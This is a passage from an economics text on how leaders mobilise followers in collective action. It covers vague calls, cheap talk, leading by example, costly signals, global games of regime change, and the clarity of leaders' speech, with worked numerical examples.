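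Appointing several informed leaders is another remedy. Suppose seven of the ten know r, and the other three join only if all seven start work. Each leader's decision controls four contributions instead of ten, so acting is worthwhile only when r is above 0.25, and the three followers can expect r to average 1.025. The dissertation finds that several leaders can improve efficiency in this way but cannot reach the first best.

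Neither remedy works in a mass movement where people never gain enough from their own effort to justify it. If r is below 1 in every possible state, its average is also below 1, whatever the leader conceals. A vague call therefore suits a small circle of organisers better than a whole population. It could work on a larger scale if an added personal benefit, such as pride in a victory, made taking part worthwhile in at least some states.

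### The price of keeping citizens uninformed

A self-interested leader can exploit the same vagueness. Suppose such a leader would gain a post worth 3 from a campaign that all five joined, and so would start one even at 0.1. Followers cannot tell whether they are looking at this leader or a congruent one. If the three states are equally likely, they should join only if

0.4 − 0.2 − 0.9(1 − λ) ≥ 0,

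so the leader's reputation λ must be at least 0.78. At a reputation of 0.8, villagers still average 2.97 each, compared with 2 under full disclosure, but in one case in fifteen they follow a self-interested leader into a campaign that costs each of them 0.5. Where failure is more dangerous, followers need much more trust. If the owner could impose a further loss of 2 on everyone who campaigned at 0.1, the required reputation would rise to 0.93.

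In *Leading the Ignorant*, Komai (2007) suggests the war in Iraq as an example of a public following an unrepresentative leader into something it would have refused if fully informed. The example shows the danger of following such a leader, but it fits the model less well because a government can pay for a war through taxes and does not need each citizen to volunteer.

Vagueness also has a drawback under an honest leader if people can choose how much to give. In Komai's numerical example, each person divides 1.25 between a project and private use, and the project's return is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Fully informed people give nothing when the return is below 0.8. Above that, they give more as the return rises, up to 0.25 at a return of 1. Their average contribution is 0.0269.

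Komai then lets followers see only whether a leader has endorsed the project. A leader who endorses a project that turns out to be poor loses some reputation. If the leader endorses every project with a return above 0.76, followers give 0.114 to each endorsed project and the average contribution rises to 0.0273. If the leader endorsed everything above 0.7, the average would fall to 0.0221, below its level under full disclosure. Even with the best threshold, average contributions rise by less than 4 per cent, because followers who cannot recognise an excellent project do not give extra to it. The much larger gains in the village depend on each person making an all-or-nothing choice.

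### When citizens learn the facts elsewhere

The campaign can survive a leak. If one follower discovers that r is 0.8, she stays at home and gets 3.2 from the work of the other four, who get 2.2 each. The remaining followers still expect 1.1 from their own work. The leader still acts at 0.8 as long as at least one follower is uninformed, because the leader's contribution and that follower's are together worth 1.6. If all four followers learn the truth, the leader stays at home too.

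Rumours can do harm even in the best state. Suppose each follower separately hears whether r is 1.4 or 0.8 from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time. After a discouraging rumour she puts the chance of 1.4 at 30 per cent, just below the one-third she needs to take part, and stays at home. So 30 per cent of followers drop out when r is 1.4 and 70 per cent when it is 0.8. A source that is right less than two-thirds of the time would keep nobody at home.

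Giving followers accurate information can also weaken a leader when nobody wants to free-ride. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, analyse a group whose members all gain if they act together. The leader knows how favourable conditions are and publicly acts first. If followers' own information is poor enough, they copy the leader and the group does what is best for it. If their information is accurate, they may fear that others have seen something discouraging and will not join in. A leader who foresees this may not act at all, even when everyone would gain. Kyriazis and Lou do not recommend always keeping followers poorly informed, since a leader may also need to learn from them.

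Banerjee, Kim and Mangla (2017) reach a related result about a manager who wants employees to invest together. When she decides to invest, she can credibly tell them only that she will invest, not how good the prospects are. This can leave everyone better off than if she had committed to full disclosure.

### Projects that need a minimum number of people

Open discussion is more useful when a project needs a set number of contributors, because one person's contribution can then be decisive. Suppose a project needs contributions from two out of three people. Success is worth 2 to each of the three, and contributing costs 1. If they have no way to agree on who will contribute, there is an equilibrium in which each person contributes half the time. The project then succeeds half the time, and each person gains 0.5 on average.

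If two of them agree to contribute, neither benefits from backing out. Each gains 1, and the third, who does not contribute, gains 2. A similar agreement at r = 0.8 in the earlier example would collapse because anyone who broke it would save 1 and lose only 0.8.

The group must still decide who contributes. Everyone would like to be the third person, who need not contribute, so each has a reason to exaggerate her costs. In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) let members of such groups send one of two messages before deciding whether to contribute. People responded strongly to the messages they received but sent their own less systematically, and the results were mixed.

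Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, returned to groups of three that needed two contributors and in which each person knew only her own cost. They compared a choice of two messages, a larger set of numerical messages and unrestricted text chat. Only chat produced significant gains, and groups that used it did as well as the theory allowed. This is encouraging for a village committee, but a crowd cannot settle who will do what as three people can. The model in Chang (2020), *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, had no informative equilibrium when the good was public, although talk could produce an efficient outcome for a club good, which a group can withhold from people who do not pay.

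Withholding the facts can be a mistake when people do not know how much a project needs. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, gave two players 10 units each and let them contribute 0, 5 or 10. If the total reached a threshold, equally likely to be 10 or 20, they shared a bonus of 30. Players who know the threshold can each give 5 when it is low and 10 when it is high, and end with 17.5 on average. If they do not know it, the best they can sustain is to give 5 each and end with 12.5 on average. They cannot sustain giving 10 each, because either player would do better on average by giving nothing and hoping that the threshold was low.

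In the experiment, players reached the threshold 27 per cent of the time without information. This rose to 39 per cent when they could buy a private signal that was right 90 per cent of the time, and to 50 per cent when they could also see whether the other player had bought one. A leader who knew the threshold could give both players the same information free of charge, provided they believed it. But a leader who cared only about success would always announce the high threshold, since 10 from each player is enough to meet either one. The players can therefore rely on the announcement only if the leader also wants to spare them unnecessary contributions.

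## Signals that cost the leader something

A leader whose words nobody believes can still convince people by doing something that would not be worthwhile if the news were bad. Suppose the leader of the canal village values a lower price at 10. A refusal that everyone joins will succeed with probability 0.6 if the governor has abandoned the canal owner, and 0.1 if the governor still backs the owner. Being followed is therefore worth 6 to a leader with good news and 1 to a leader with bad news. Now suppose the leader stops paying a week before everyone else, in full view of the village, and loses crops worth 3 when the owner shuts off the water. The leader still gains 3 overall if the news is good but would lose 2 if it were bad, so villagers who see the early refusal can conclude that the news is good.

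Any loss between 1 and 6 works in this example. A leader would accept a loss of 0.5 whether the news was good or bad, so villagers would learn nothing from it, and no leader would accept a loss of 7. The loss needed also depends on the leader's other rewards. If a large turnout brought the leader fame worth 5 whether or not the refusal succeeded, being followed would be worth 11 with good news and 6 with bad. Only a loss of more than 6 would then convince villagers who knew about the fame.

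### Working first, in view of the others

*Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) applies this idea to a team whose members follow voluntarily and whose leader has reasons to mislead them. Only the leader knows the team's productivity, θ, which is the output each unit of effort adds. In a simple version, the N members share the output equally, and a person who exerts effort e incurs a disutility of e²/2.

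Each unit of effort brings the whole team θ, so the efficient effort is θ. But the person who makes the effort receives only θ/N, so even if everybody knows θ, each person free-rides and works only θ/N.

When only the leader knows θ, an announcement is cheap talk. The leader gains from everyone else's effort and so would always claim that θ is high. But suppose the leader works first and the others can see how hard. If they expect a leader to work kθ, they infer from an effort of e that productivity is e/k, and each of the N − 1 followers works e/(kN). One more unit of the leader's effort therefore brings in (N − 1)/(kN) units from the followers. The leader receives θ/N for every unit, and so works up to the point where

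e = (θ/N)[1 + (N − 1)/(kN)].

The followers' expectation is correct if e = kθ. Substituting this gives k² − k/N − (N − 1)/N² = 0, and the positive solution is

k = [1 + √(4N − 3)] / (2N).

In a team of three, k is 2/3, so the leader works 0.67θ and each follower works 0.33θ. Zhou (2012) gives the same figures when restating Hermalin's result in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*.

The leader's effort is believable because a less productive leader would lose by imitating a more productive one. If θ is 3, the leader works 2 and each follower works 1. To pass for a leader with a θ of 6, this leader would have to work 4, and each follower would then work 2. Total effort would rise from 4 to 8. The leader receives 1 per unit and so would gain 4, but the leader's cost of effort would rise by 6, from 2 to 8. A leader whose θ really is 6 receives 2 per unit, so the same increase in total effort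 is worth 8, which is more than the added cost of 6.

The team does better this way than if everybody had known θ from the start. Followers work 0.33θ in both cases, but the leader now works twice as hard, because slacking would discourage the others. Everyone was working too little to begin with, so the extra effort is a gain. The team's output minus its costs rises from 0.83θ² to θ², out of a possible 1.5θ². Followers receive more than all of this gain. Each follower goes from 0.28θ² to 0.39θ², while the leader falls from 0.28θ² to 0.22θ². A leader who could prove θ with documents would therefore prefer to do so, and the followers would be worse off. The followers learn θ exactly, which they would not from a vague call, but they benefit only because the leader has to work harder to convince them.

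| Team size (N) | Each follower's effort | Leader's effort | Total effort | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33θ | 0.67θ | 1.33θ | 3θ |
| 7 | 0.14θ | 0.43θ | 1.29θ | 7θ |
| 21 | 0.05θ | 0.24θ | 1.19θ | 21θ |
| 91 | 0.01θ | 0.11θ | 1.10θ | 91θ |

(If everyone knew θ, total effort would be θ in a team of any size.)

In the team of 91, the leader works ten times as hard as anyone else, but total effort is only 10 per cent higher than it would be if everyone knew θ. Leading by example can make good news believable in a large group, but it does very little to reduce free-riding there.

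Zhou found that a team can do better when each member sees only the effort of the person before them. In a team of three, the third member sees the second's effort but not the leader's, so the second has someone to convince and works 0.54θ instead of 0.33θ. This gives the leader more reason to impress the second member, so the leader works 0.73θ, and the team's net gain rises from θ² to 1.14θ². Zhou concludes that a charity should approach donors one after another without showing each of them the whole history of gifts. The calculation assumes that each member observes the previous person's effort perfectly. In a long chain of village organisers, one lazy or unlucky member would mislead everybody further down.

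A leader can also give something up without doing any extra work. *Leadership in Teams*, which reports an experiment on both methods, describes this as giving up part of the leader's payoff. In the team of three, if productivity θ can be as low as zero, the sacrifice that makes exaggeration unprofitable is θ²/9. When θ is 3, the leader gives up 1, and everyone then works 1. Leading by example leaves the same leader only 0.5 worse off than if everyone had known θ, because the leader shares in what the extra work produces. A leader who wants to be believed therefore loses less by spending months organising than by going on hunger strike, provided that followers can see the work.

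### Charisma and costly appeals

Some leaders seem to move people without working first or giving anything up. *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?* (Hermalin, 2014) examines why even people who are immune to a stirring speech might respond to one. In its model, the leader knows θ and can either prove it or make an emotional appeal with no facts. Emotional followers respond to the appeal by working as if θ were equal to the leader's charisma. Sober followers reason that a leader with good facts would have presented them.

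Suppose there are equal numbers of each kind, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person's effort equals their estimate of θ. A leader with a charisma of 0.6 then makes an emotional appeal whenever θ is below 0.4, so sober followers who hear one put θ at 0.2 on average. A leader with a charisma of 0.9 makes one whenever θ is below 0.6, so sober followers put θ at 0.3 on average. Sober followers work harder for the more charismatic leader, although charm has no effect on them, because this leader appeals to emotion even when the facts are fairly good.

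Charisma also has a drawback, because it can replace useful action. If finding out θ takes effort, a very charismatic leader may not try, since the speech will work anyway. Hermalin suggests this as one reason studies of charismatic leaders have reached mixed conclusions.

A February 2014 draft of *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?* also covers leaders who cannot prove their claims. If appeals cost the leader nothing, followers can interpret them in almost any way in equilibrium, and may even take silence as better news than an appeal. If an appeal costs the leader something, there is an equilibrium in which the leader appeals only when θ is high enough, because followers' extra effort produces more when θ is high. Sober followers then work harder after an appeal than after silence.

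One of the draft's examples has 50 followers of each kind and an appeal that costs the leader 5. If the leader's charisma is 0.6, the leader speaks whenever θ is above about 0.1. Sober followers estimate θ at 0.55 after an appeal and at 0.05 after silence. The appeal reveals little because a cost of 5 is small compared with the output of about 31 that follows an average appeal, so the cost deters only leaders with very bad news.

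According to the draft, more charismatic leaders may set a better or a worse example, depending on how charisma works. If the leader must choose between using charm and leading by example, a less charismatic leader who leads by example works harder than a more charismatic one would. If charisma instead makes followers want to match what the leader does, a more charismatic leader works harder, because the example has more effect.

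### Reforming further than necessary

Governments have a similar problem when they announce a reform that the public expects them to reverse. In *Promises, Promises*, Rodrik (1988) considered a country that abolishes its import tariffs in return for foreign aid. The public cannot tell whether its government is a genuine reformer that intends to keep tariffs at zero, or a redistributive government that uses tariff revenue to enrich a favoured group and may restore them once the aid arrives.

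The doubt harms the economy even if the reformer is genuine. People who expect imports to become more expensive buy more of them now and save less, so investment falls. In Rodrik's two-period model, people make these choices before they learn the government's true intentions, so expecting a reversal does as much harm as an actual one. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the expected tariff.

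A genuine reformer can remove the doubt by going beyond free trade and subsidising imports in the first period. Copying this is especially unattractive to the redistributive government, because it would have to spend money on everyone's purchases that it wants to give to its favoured group. The subsidy would also shift purchases out of the later period, when that government plans to tax them. If the subsidy is high enough, the redistributive government would rather forgo the aid and keep its tariffs.

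The signal also hurts the reformer, because a temporary subsidy makes imports cheap now compared with later, which discourages saving just as the fear of a future tariff does. The signal is therefore worth sending only if the subsidy causes less distortion than the doubt it removes. If t is the tariff that people expect, the highest subsidy worth paying is t/(1 + t). For example, if the public sees an even chance that a 50 per cent tariff will return, t is about 25 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. If a 10 per cent subsidy is enough to deter imitators, the reformer should pay it, but if it takes 30 per cent, the reformer does better to set tariffs at zero and accept the doubt. Promising to continue the subsidy would reduce the distortion, but people would not believe the promise, because the reformer would have no reason to keep it.

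Foreign aid makes the problem worse because it gives the redistributive government a reason to pretend to be a reformer. A genuine reformer still would not usually ask donors for less, because when a small subsidy is enough to deter imitators, the lost aid would cost more than the subsidy. Asking for less may be worthwhile if the necessary subsidy is large.

Rodrik cites a review of 37 trade liberalisations in 19 countries, in which reforms that began with major measures were more likely to survive. This fits the theory, but strong support for a government could explain both the bold start and the survival, even if the boldness convinced no one. Rodrik also acknowledges that governments short of revenue would find a subsidy harder to afford. Many reformers who depend on foreign aid are short of revenue.

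### Social reform before revolution

The leader of a movement can take on a smaller task before attempting a revolution. *Social Reform as a Path to Political Leadership* (Bhalla, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2019) models a leader who is either political, and wants to replace the regime, or wants only social improvements. Neither the regime nor the citizens know which, and nobody knows how able a political leader is. In each of two periods, the leader calls for a revolution or a social movement, the regime decides whether to use force, and citizens decide whether to join. The chance of success is the leader's ability multiplied by turnout. A revolution in the first period ends the game, so a leader who fails at it gets no second attempt.

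A social movement's success is evidence of its leader's ability. Suppose a political leader's ability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and half of all citizens join. The movement succeeds with probability 0.3. Success raises the probability that the leader has the higher ability from 50 to 67 per cent, and failure lowers it to 43 per cent. If the regime uses force and halves the turnout, the probability of success drops to 0.15. Failure is then weaker evidence against the leader and lowers the probability only to 47 per cent, but the regime still benefits because the leader is half as likely to gain a reputation for ability.

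Leaders with political aims call for revolution at once if their reputation for ability is very good or very poor. Those in between begin with social reform and pose as non-political, although this delays the revolution and risks an early failure. A regime that can easily use force therefore represses even movements with no political aims. Surprisingly, it represses leaders with a wider range of reputations when they seem less likely to be political, because a political leader then gains more from posing as non-political. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the Chinese government has reacted so strongly to the Falun Gong religious movement.

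Gandhi's career followed this path. After returning to India in 1915, he led local campaigns against indigo planters in Champaran and mill owners in Ahmedabad. He launched the non-cooperation movement against British rule only in 1920. Lech Wałęsa became prominent in Poland by organising a strike at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk. These examples show that this path can work, but not how often it does, because leaders whose first campaigns failed seldom become well known. The early campaigns are also better evidence of ability than of selflessness, since ambitious leaders have good reason to run them too. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence either way about what Gandhi and Wałęsa ultimately intended.

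### When punishment makes a critic believable

The leader's loss can come from the regime, as punishment for speaking out. In Sander's model of leaders who provoke punishment, the regime first decides how harshly to punish critics. A leader who may be an ideologue or a power-seeker then decides whether to speak out, and citizens decide whether to revolt. An ideologue would change the political system after winning, while a power-seeker would keep it and enjoy the office. Citizens value taking part only if they believe the movement will change the system.

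Suppose office is worth 4 to either type of leader, and an ideologue gains a further 3 from changing the system. Taking part would be worth 5 to citizens if they were sure the leader was an ideologue. They think there is a 30 per cent chance of this, so without more information taking part is worth 1.5. Punishment harms a citizen half as much as it harms the leader.

| Cost of punishment to the leader | Cost to a citizen | Who would speak out to win citizens' support | Result |
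|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | both | citizens revolt without knowing the leader's motives |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | both | speaking out would prove nothing, so citizens stay at home |
| 5 | 2.5 | only an ideologue | citizens follow a leader who speaks out |
| 8 | 4 | neither | nobody speaks out and citizens stay at home |

Raising the punishment from 3.5 to 5 therefore makes the regime less secure, because the higher punishment deters power-seekers and citizens can then trust anyone who still speaks out. Silence is also an equilibrium at 5, if citizens would assume that any critic is probably a power-seeker. A regime that knew these numbers would stop at 3.5. Where no such safe middle level exists, a regime may still choose the third row over the fourth, because heavier repression takes more resources and an ideologue may never appear.

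Sander concludes that leaders sometimes have to fail before they can succeed. Nelson Mandela spent 27 years in prison and became the symbol of resistance to apartheid. Alexei Navalny returned to Russia after surviving a poisoning, although he expected the authorities to arrest him, and he died in prison in 2024. His death shows that the punishment that makes a leader believable can also prevent them from leading. The model leaves this out, along with free-riding and coordination among the citizens, whom Sander treats as a single group.

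### Radical demands

A leader can also gain credibility by accepting a lower chance that the movement will succeed. In Chen and Suen's model, a radical leader has to propose an even larger reform to convince citizens that conditions are bad.

In this example, the status quo is 0, and the leader's ideal reform is 7.5 if conditions are mild and 10 if they are severe. The closer a successful reform moves policy to this ideal, the more the leader gains. In the table, citizens are assumed to take a proposal of 5 as a sign of mild conditions and the larger proposals as signs of severe ones.

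| Proposed reform | Chance of success | Leader's expected gain, mild conditions | Leader's expected gain, severe conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The leader cannot convince anyone that conditions are severe by proposing 6, because the leader would also propose 6 if they were mild. Proposing 9 can convince people, because under mild conditions the leader would rather propose 5. But the movement then succeeds with probability 0.3 when conditions are severe and 0.4 when they are mild, so reform is less likely when people need it more. Chen and Suen prove that this reversal can happen if the leader is radical enough. They suggest that it may help explain why there are fewer mass uprisings than one would expect from the number of unstable societies. A moderate leader avoids the problem, because citizens know that a moderate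 has no wish to exaggerate.

Radical demands also change who leads. The most moderate leaders dislike the agenda and its poor prospects, so they drop out. The remaining leaders are more radical on average and propose a more radical agenda, which drives out the next most moderate members. This process eventually settles, but even under mild conditions the movement then asks for more than its original leaders would have.

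Chen and Suen's main example is the campaign for a democratically elected chief executive in Hong Kong. Moderates sought as much democracy as the territory's constitution allowed, while the Occupy Central movement planned civil disobedience. One of its leaders, Benny Tai, acknowledged that many people thought the movement too radical. Student leaders then took over and blocked major roads for 77 days without winning any change to the electoral system. The shift towards more radical leaders fits the theory. But Chen and Suen report that a class boycott and police use of tear gas sped up events, and the Chinese government might have rejected a moderate proposal too.

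### Conviction without congruence

All these signals depend on how much a leader wants to win, and a leader may want to win for bad reasons. In Majumdar and Mukand's model, success may be worth as much to a self-interested leader in the narrow-gain state as to a congruent leader in the broad-gain state. If turnout, and therefore the chance of success, is the same in both cases, any sacrifice that is worthwhile for the congruent leader is also worthwhile for the self-interested one. A sacrifice can therefore convince citizens that the state is not hopeless, since neither leader would make one to lead a hopeless attempt, but citizens cannot tell from it who will gain.

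A sacrifice reveals a leader's motives only if a leader with the wrong motives would lose more by making it. Rodrik's import subsidy meets this condition because it spends the revenue that a false reformer wants. Suppose that in the village's narrow-gain state only the large farms at the head of the canal would get cheaper water. A leader who owned one of these farms could sell it before calling for the refusal, and would then gain nothing from a narrow success. By contrast, spending a month in the governor's jail would show only that the leader badly wanted the price to fall.

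A very large sacrifice can even make it less likely that a leader is congruent. Suppose there are ten possible leaders, of whom four are congruent, four are opportunists and two are fanatics whose programme would harm most citizens. Victory is worth 7 to each congruent leader, 4 to each opportunist and 12 to each fanatic. Before any signal, the chance that a leader is congruent is 40 per cent. If leading the movement brings a punishment of 5, the opportunists drop out and the chance rises to 67 per cent. If the punishment is 8, the congruent leaders drop out too and the chance falls to zero, because only the fanatics are left.

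Sander takes this danger seriously and cites Kim's finding that ideologically motivated revolutionary leaders are more likely than other leaders to commit mass killings of unarmed citizens. The revolutions in Iran and Cuba both fundamentally changed the political system without making it democratic. Fidel Castro, who led Cuba's, had gone to prison after his first attempt failed. However, Callais and Young found that constitutions adopted after successful revolutions were 22 to 28 per cent more likely to be associated with democracy in practice. They did not separate harsh regimes from mild ones, so their result does not show whether leaders who had suffered more for the cause governed better.

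## Making sure everyone expects everyone else to act

A villager may believe everything the leader says about the governor and the canal owner but still pay for her water, because she doubts that enough neighbours will refuse to pay.

People can sometimes solve coordination problems like this one without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would work just as well if both people went there, but the station stands out, and each person can guess that it stands out to the other. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

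A leader can create a focal point by naming a day for the refusal. Any day would work, as long as everyone chose the same one. But naming a day settles only when to act, and villagers must still decide whether to refuse. Paying as usual is also a focal point, because everyone did it last month.

### The same news in private and in public

If a leader writes to each villager privately, none of them can be sure who else has heard the news, whereas an announcement in the square makes it common knowledge.

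In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, Chwe (1998) argued that solving a coordination problem requires common knowledge, and that ceremonies therefore matter for their publicity as well as their content. People who sit in a circle facing inwards can see that the others are paying attention. Companies advertise "social" goods, which people want more if others have them, on popular and expensive television shows. Ten adverts on small channels might reach as many people, but no viewer would know how many others had seen one. *From weddings to football the value of communal activities* applies Chwe's argument to a presidential inauguration, where everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching.

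*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) tested the idea in an experiment with pairs of people. Each person could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More people tried to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both of them, or when each learned the payoffs separately. This is good evidence that making information public affects behaviour in itself, but the participants risked only the smaller profit from working alone, and each had to predict just one other person. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, Pinker (2025) extends the argument to political power and to revolutions that seem to start without warning.

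### A regime of uncertain strength

Economists use global games to study larger groups. In these games, each person has a slightly different impression of the facts. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys them.

In the regime-change version, θ is the regime's strength, meaning the share of citizens who must act to bring it down. Taking part costs c, and each participant gains b if the regime falls. People who stay at home gain nothing, so nobody free-rides. If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. Either everyone acts and the regime falls, or nobody acts and it survives.

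Now suppose that each citizen's only information about θ is a private impression that may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Let c/b be 0.4, so that a citizen acts only if she thinks the chance of success is at least 40 per cent.

If θ is 0.7, impressions range from 0.6 to 0.8, so everyone can be sure that θ is no higher than 0.9 and that the regime would fall if all citizens acted. But a citizen with an impression of 0.8 must allow that θ could be 0.9, in which case a neighbour might have an impression of 1.0 and fear that no crowd could win. So although everyone knows that the regime can be beaten, some citizens can't be sure that everyone else knows this.

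Such doubts can keep people at home even when their impressions are encouraging. A citizen with an impression above 1.02 stays at home whatever she expects of others, because even full turnout would have less than a 40 per cent chance of success. Without these people, any regime stronger than 0.93 survives, so citizens with impressions above 0.95 stay at home too. Their absence means that regimes stronger than 0.88 also survive, so everyone with an impression above 0.90 stays at home. The cutoff for staying at home keeps falling in smaller and smaller steps and stops at 0.62.

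The same reasoning applies starting from the lowest impressions. Citizens with impressions below 0.02 think the regime is likely enough to collapse by itself that they act whatever others do. This persuades people with impressions up to 0.12 to join, then those up to 0.20, and so on until the process also stops at 0.62. There is therefore only one equilibrium, in which everyone with an impression below 0.62 acts and the regime falls if θ is 0.6 or lower.

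The general formula comes from looking at the strength θ* at which the regime only just falls. In the example, when θ is 0.6, the most hopeful citizens have an impression of 0.5 and are sure of success, while the least hopeful have an impression of 0.7 and are sure of failure. Estimates of the chance of success cover the range between 0 and 1 evenly. Morris and Shadmehr prove that this is true whatever pattern the errors follow, because citizens cannot tell whether they are more or less hopeful than other people. Those whose estimate is at least c/b act, and they make up a share 1 − c/b of the population. At the tipping point, this share equals the regime's strength, so

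θ* = 1 − c/b.

In the example, regimes with strengths between 0.6 and 1 survive, although the citizens could bring them down and would all gain by doing so. Turnout drops sharply near the threshold, from 85 per cent when θ is 0.55 to 10 per cent when it is 0.7. The formula still holds approximately when citizens have some prior information about θ, as long as their private impressions are accurate enough.

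Citizens can behave this way without working through the long chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin show that each citizen need only assume that the share of others who will act is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that at least a share θ will act is then 1 − θ, so taking part is worthwhile if b(1 − θ) is at least c.

A leader can raise the threshold by making participation easier or success more rewarding. If c/b falls from 0.4 to 0.2, regimes with strengths up to 0.8 fall, instead of only those up to 0.6. A committed core of citizens who always act also raises the threshold. If they make up 20 per cent of the population, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.6 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

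### Honour for different amounts of effort

In Morris and Shadmehr's model, the regime falls if citizens' total effort reaches its strength. Honouring only those who meet a single standard works best when each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last.

Each extra unit of effort is usually harder than the last. Suppose the burden of an effort e is e² and full honour is worth 1. The best single standard is then 0.58, which brings down regimes with strengths up to 0.38. The leader can do better by also giving partial honour for smaller efforts. Under the best scheme, full honour requires an effort of 0.61, and a quarter of that effort earns an eighth of the honour. This brings down regimes with strengths up to 0.41.

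At the tipping point, the more hopeful half of the population gives the full 0.61 and forms the vanguard. A citizen who puts the chance of success at 25 per cent gives 0.15, whereas under a single standard she would give nothing. The leader cannot be much more generous to her, because some of the vanguard would reduce their efforts to match hers.

Morris and Shadmehr also find that the regime is less likely to fall if its potential opponents differ more from one another, for example in how much they have suffered under it. In many earlier models, inequality in the population as a whole makes a regime less stable. Both can be true, since inequality may increase the number of potential opponents while making them harder to organise.

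### What a public announcement adds

More accurate private information does not make reform succeed when the regime's strength is between 0.6 and 1. Even if citizens' private impressions were wrong by no more than 0.001, they would act only on impressions below 0.6002. Nobody would act against a regime of strength 0.7, although everyone would know its strength almost exactly. A leader who visited every household with the facts would therefore achieve nothing unless each household knew about the other visits.

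A public report has more influence because it also helps citizens predict one another's actions. The table shows which regimes fall when private impressions have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1 and everyone hears the same report of θ.

| Typical error of the public report | Strength reported | Regimes that fall |
|---|---|---|
| no report | – | those below 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | those below 0.66 |
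| 0.5 | 0.9 | those below 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | almost all below 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | almost all below 1, or almost none above 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | almost none above 0 |

A rough report only moves the threshold, but an accurate one can bring back the two outcomes that exist when everyone knows θ. After an accurate report of 0.7, citizens have good reason to do whatever they expect others to do, whether that is acting or staying at home.

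The condition for this depends on both kinds of information. Let s be the typical error of private impressions, S that of the public report and y the strength reported. Citizens act if their impression is below some cutoff x*. At the tipping point, the share of citizens with impressions below x* must equal θ*, and a citizen whose impression is exactly x* must put the chance of success at c/b. If the errors follow a normal distribution, combining these two requirements gives

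(θ* − y)/S² − Φ⁻¹(θ*)/s = √(1/S² + 1/s²) · Φ⁻¹(c/b),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. As θ* rises, the first term on the left rises at a rate of 1/S², while the second lowers the total at a rate of at least √(2π)/s. If the second effect is always at least as strong, only one θ* solves the equation. Several equilibria are therefore possible only if

S² < s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

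If each person's own impression has an error of 0.1, the public report must have an error below 0.2 to bring back several equilibria, so it can work even if it is only about half as accurate as those impressions. If the private error falls to 0.01, the public error must be below 0.063.

A trusted leader who publicly reports that θ is 0.7 makes success possible, but not guaranteed, where private visits would have failed. The leader must also convince citizens that others will follow the call, which requires social credibility. Citizens have reason to doubt a leader who cares only about turnout, since such a leader would rather report 0.2.

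Events can play the same role as announcements. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, note that publicly visible market prices can restore multiple equilibria in models of financial crises. The size of an early demonstration may have the same effect on a movement. Morris and Shin also raise the objection that it may be unclear what the private and public signals correspond to in real life. The condition explains why publicity matters, but it can't be used to predict whether a given speech will start an uprising.

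### Good judgement and clear speech

Citizens who have decided to act must also choose a tactic, and a poor one that everyone adopts may achieve more than several good ones that divide the movement. Dewan and Myatt (2008) study this problem in *The Qualities of Leadership*, using the example of party activists. Each activist wants to support the best policy but also to stay close to what the others support. The activists learn about both from leaders' speeches.

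A leader's message can go wrong in two ways. The leader may misjudge which policy is best, with an error of variance J, or listeners may each understand the speech differently, with an error of variance M. If activists put a weight w on choosing the best policy and 1 − w on unity, a leader's influence is proportional to

1 / (wJ + M).

Misunderstandings matter more than judgement errors because they divide the party as well as misleading it. Judgement errors mislead everyone in the same direction, so the party stays united.

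Suppose one leader has good judgement but speaks unclearly (J = 1, M = 4), and another speaks clearly but has poorer judgement (J = 4, M = 1). If activists care only about the policy, the two have equal influence. If activists care equally about policy and unity, the clear speaker has 60 per cent of the influence. This rises to 75 per cent if the weight on policy, w, is 0.1. A movement whose members face prison if they act alone is closer to this last case, so it may follow the clear speaker despite that leader's poorer judgement.

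Activists also have limited time, and they spend it on the clearest speakers. But the sooner they understand a leader, the more time they have for rivals, which can give leaders a reason to be less clear. Suppose w is 0.5 and a leader has J = 0.5 and M = 0.25, while a rival has J = 1 and M = 1.5. Activists then listen only to the leader. If the leader spoke more clearly and reduced M to 0.04, they would spend about 14 per cent of their time on the rival. The leader's influence would fall only to about 97.5 per cent, because the rival would still be hard to follow. Vagueness therefore appeals mainly to leaders who want an audience for its own sake, and these leaders speak more clearly when followers care more about unity.

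Leaders may also say less for the good of their followers. In *On the Rhetorical Strategies of Leaders* (Dewan and Myatt, 2009), each activist wants to be close to every other activist, not just to the party's average position. An activist who moves towards the centre then helps everyone else, but activists ignore this benefit and so listen too little to clear speakers. In an example where activists care equally about policy and unity, they give the clear speaker 60 per cent of the influence, but 65 per cent would be best for the party. A well-meaning leader with excellent judgement may therefore speak less, to give people more time to listen to someone clearer. If a leader cares more than the followers do about choosing the right policy, however, that leader speaks less only when clearer than the other speakers.

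Dewan and Myatt assume that leaders report their opinions honestly and that everyone takes part. Clear speech would not help a leader whose motives people distrust.

### Leaders who keep to the plan

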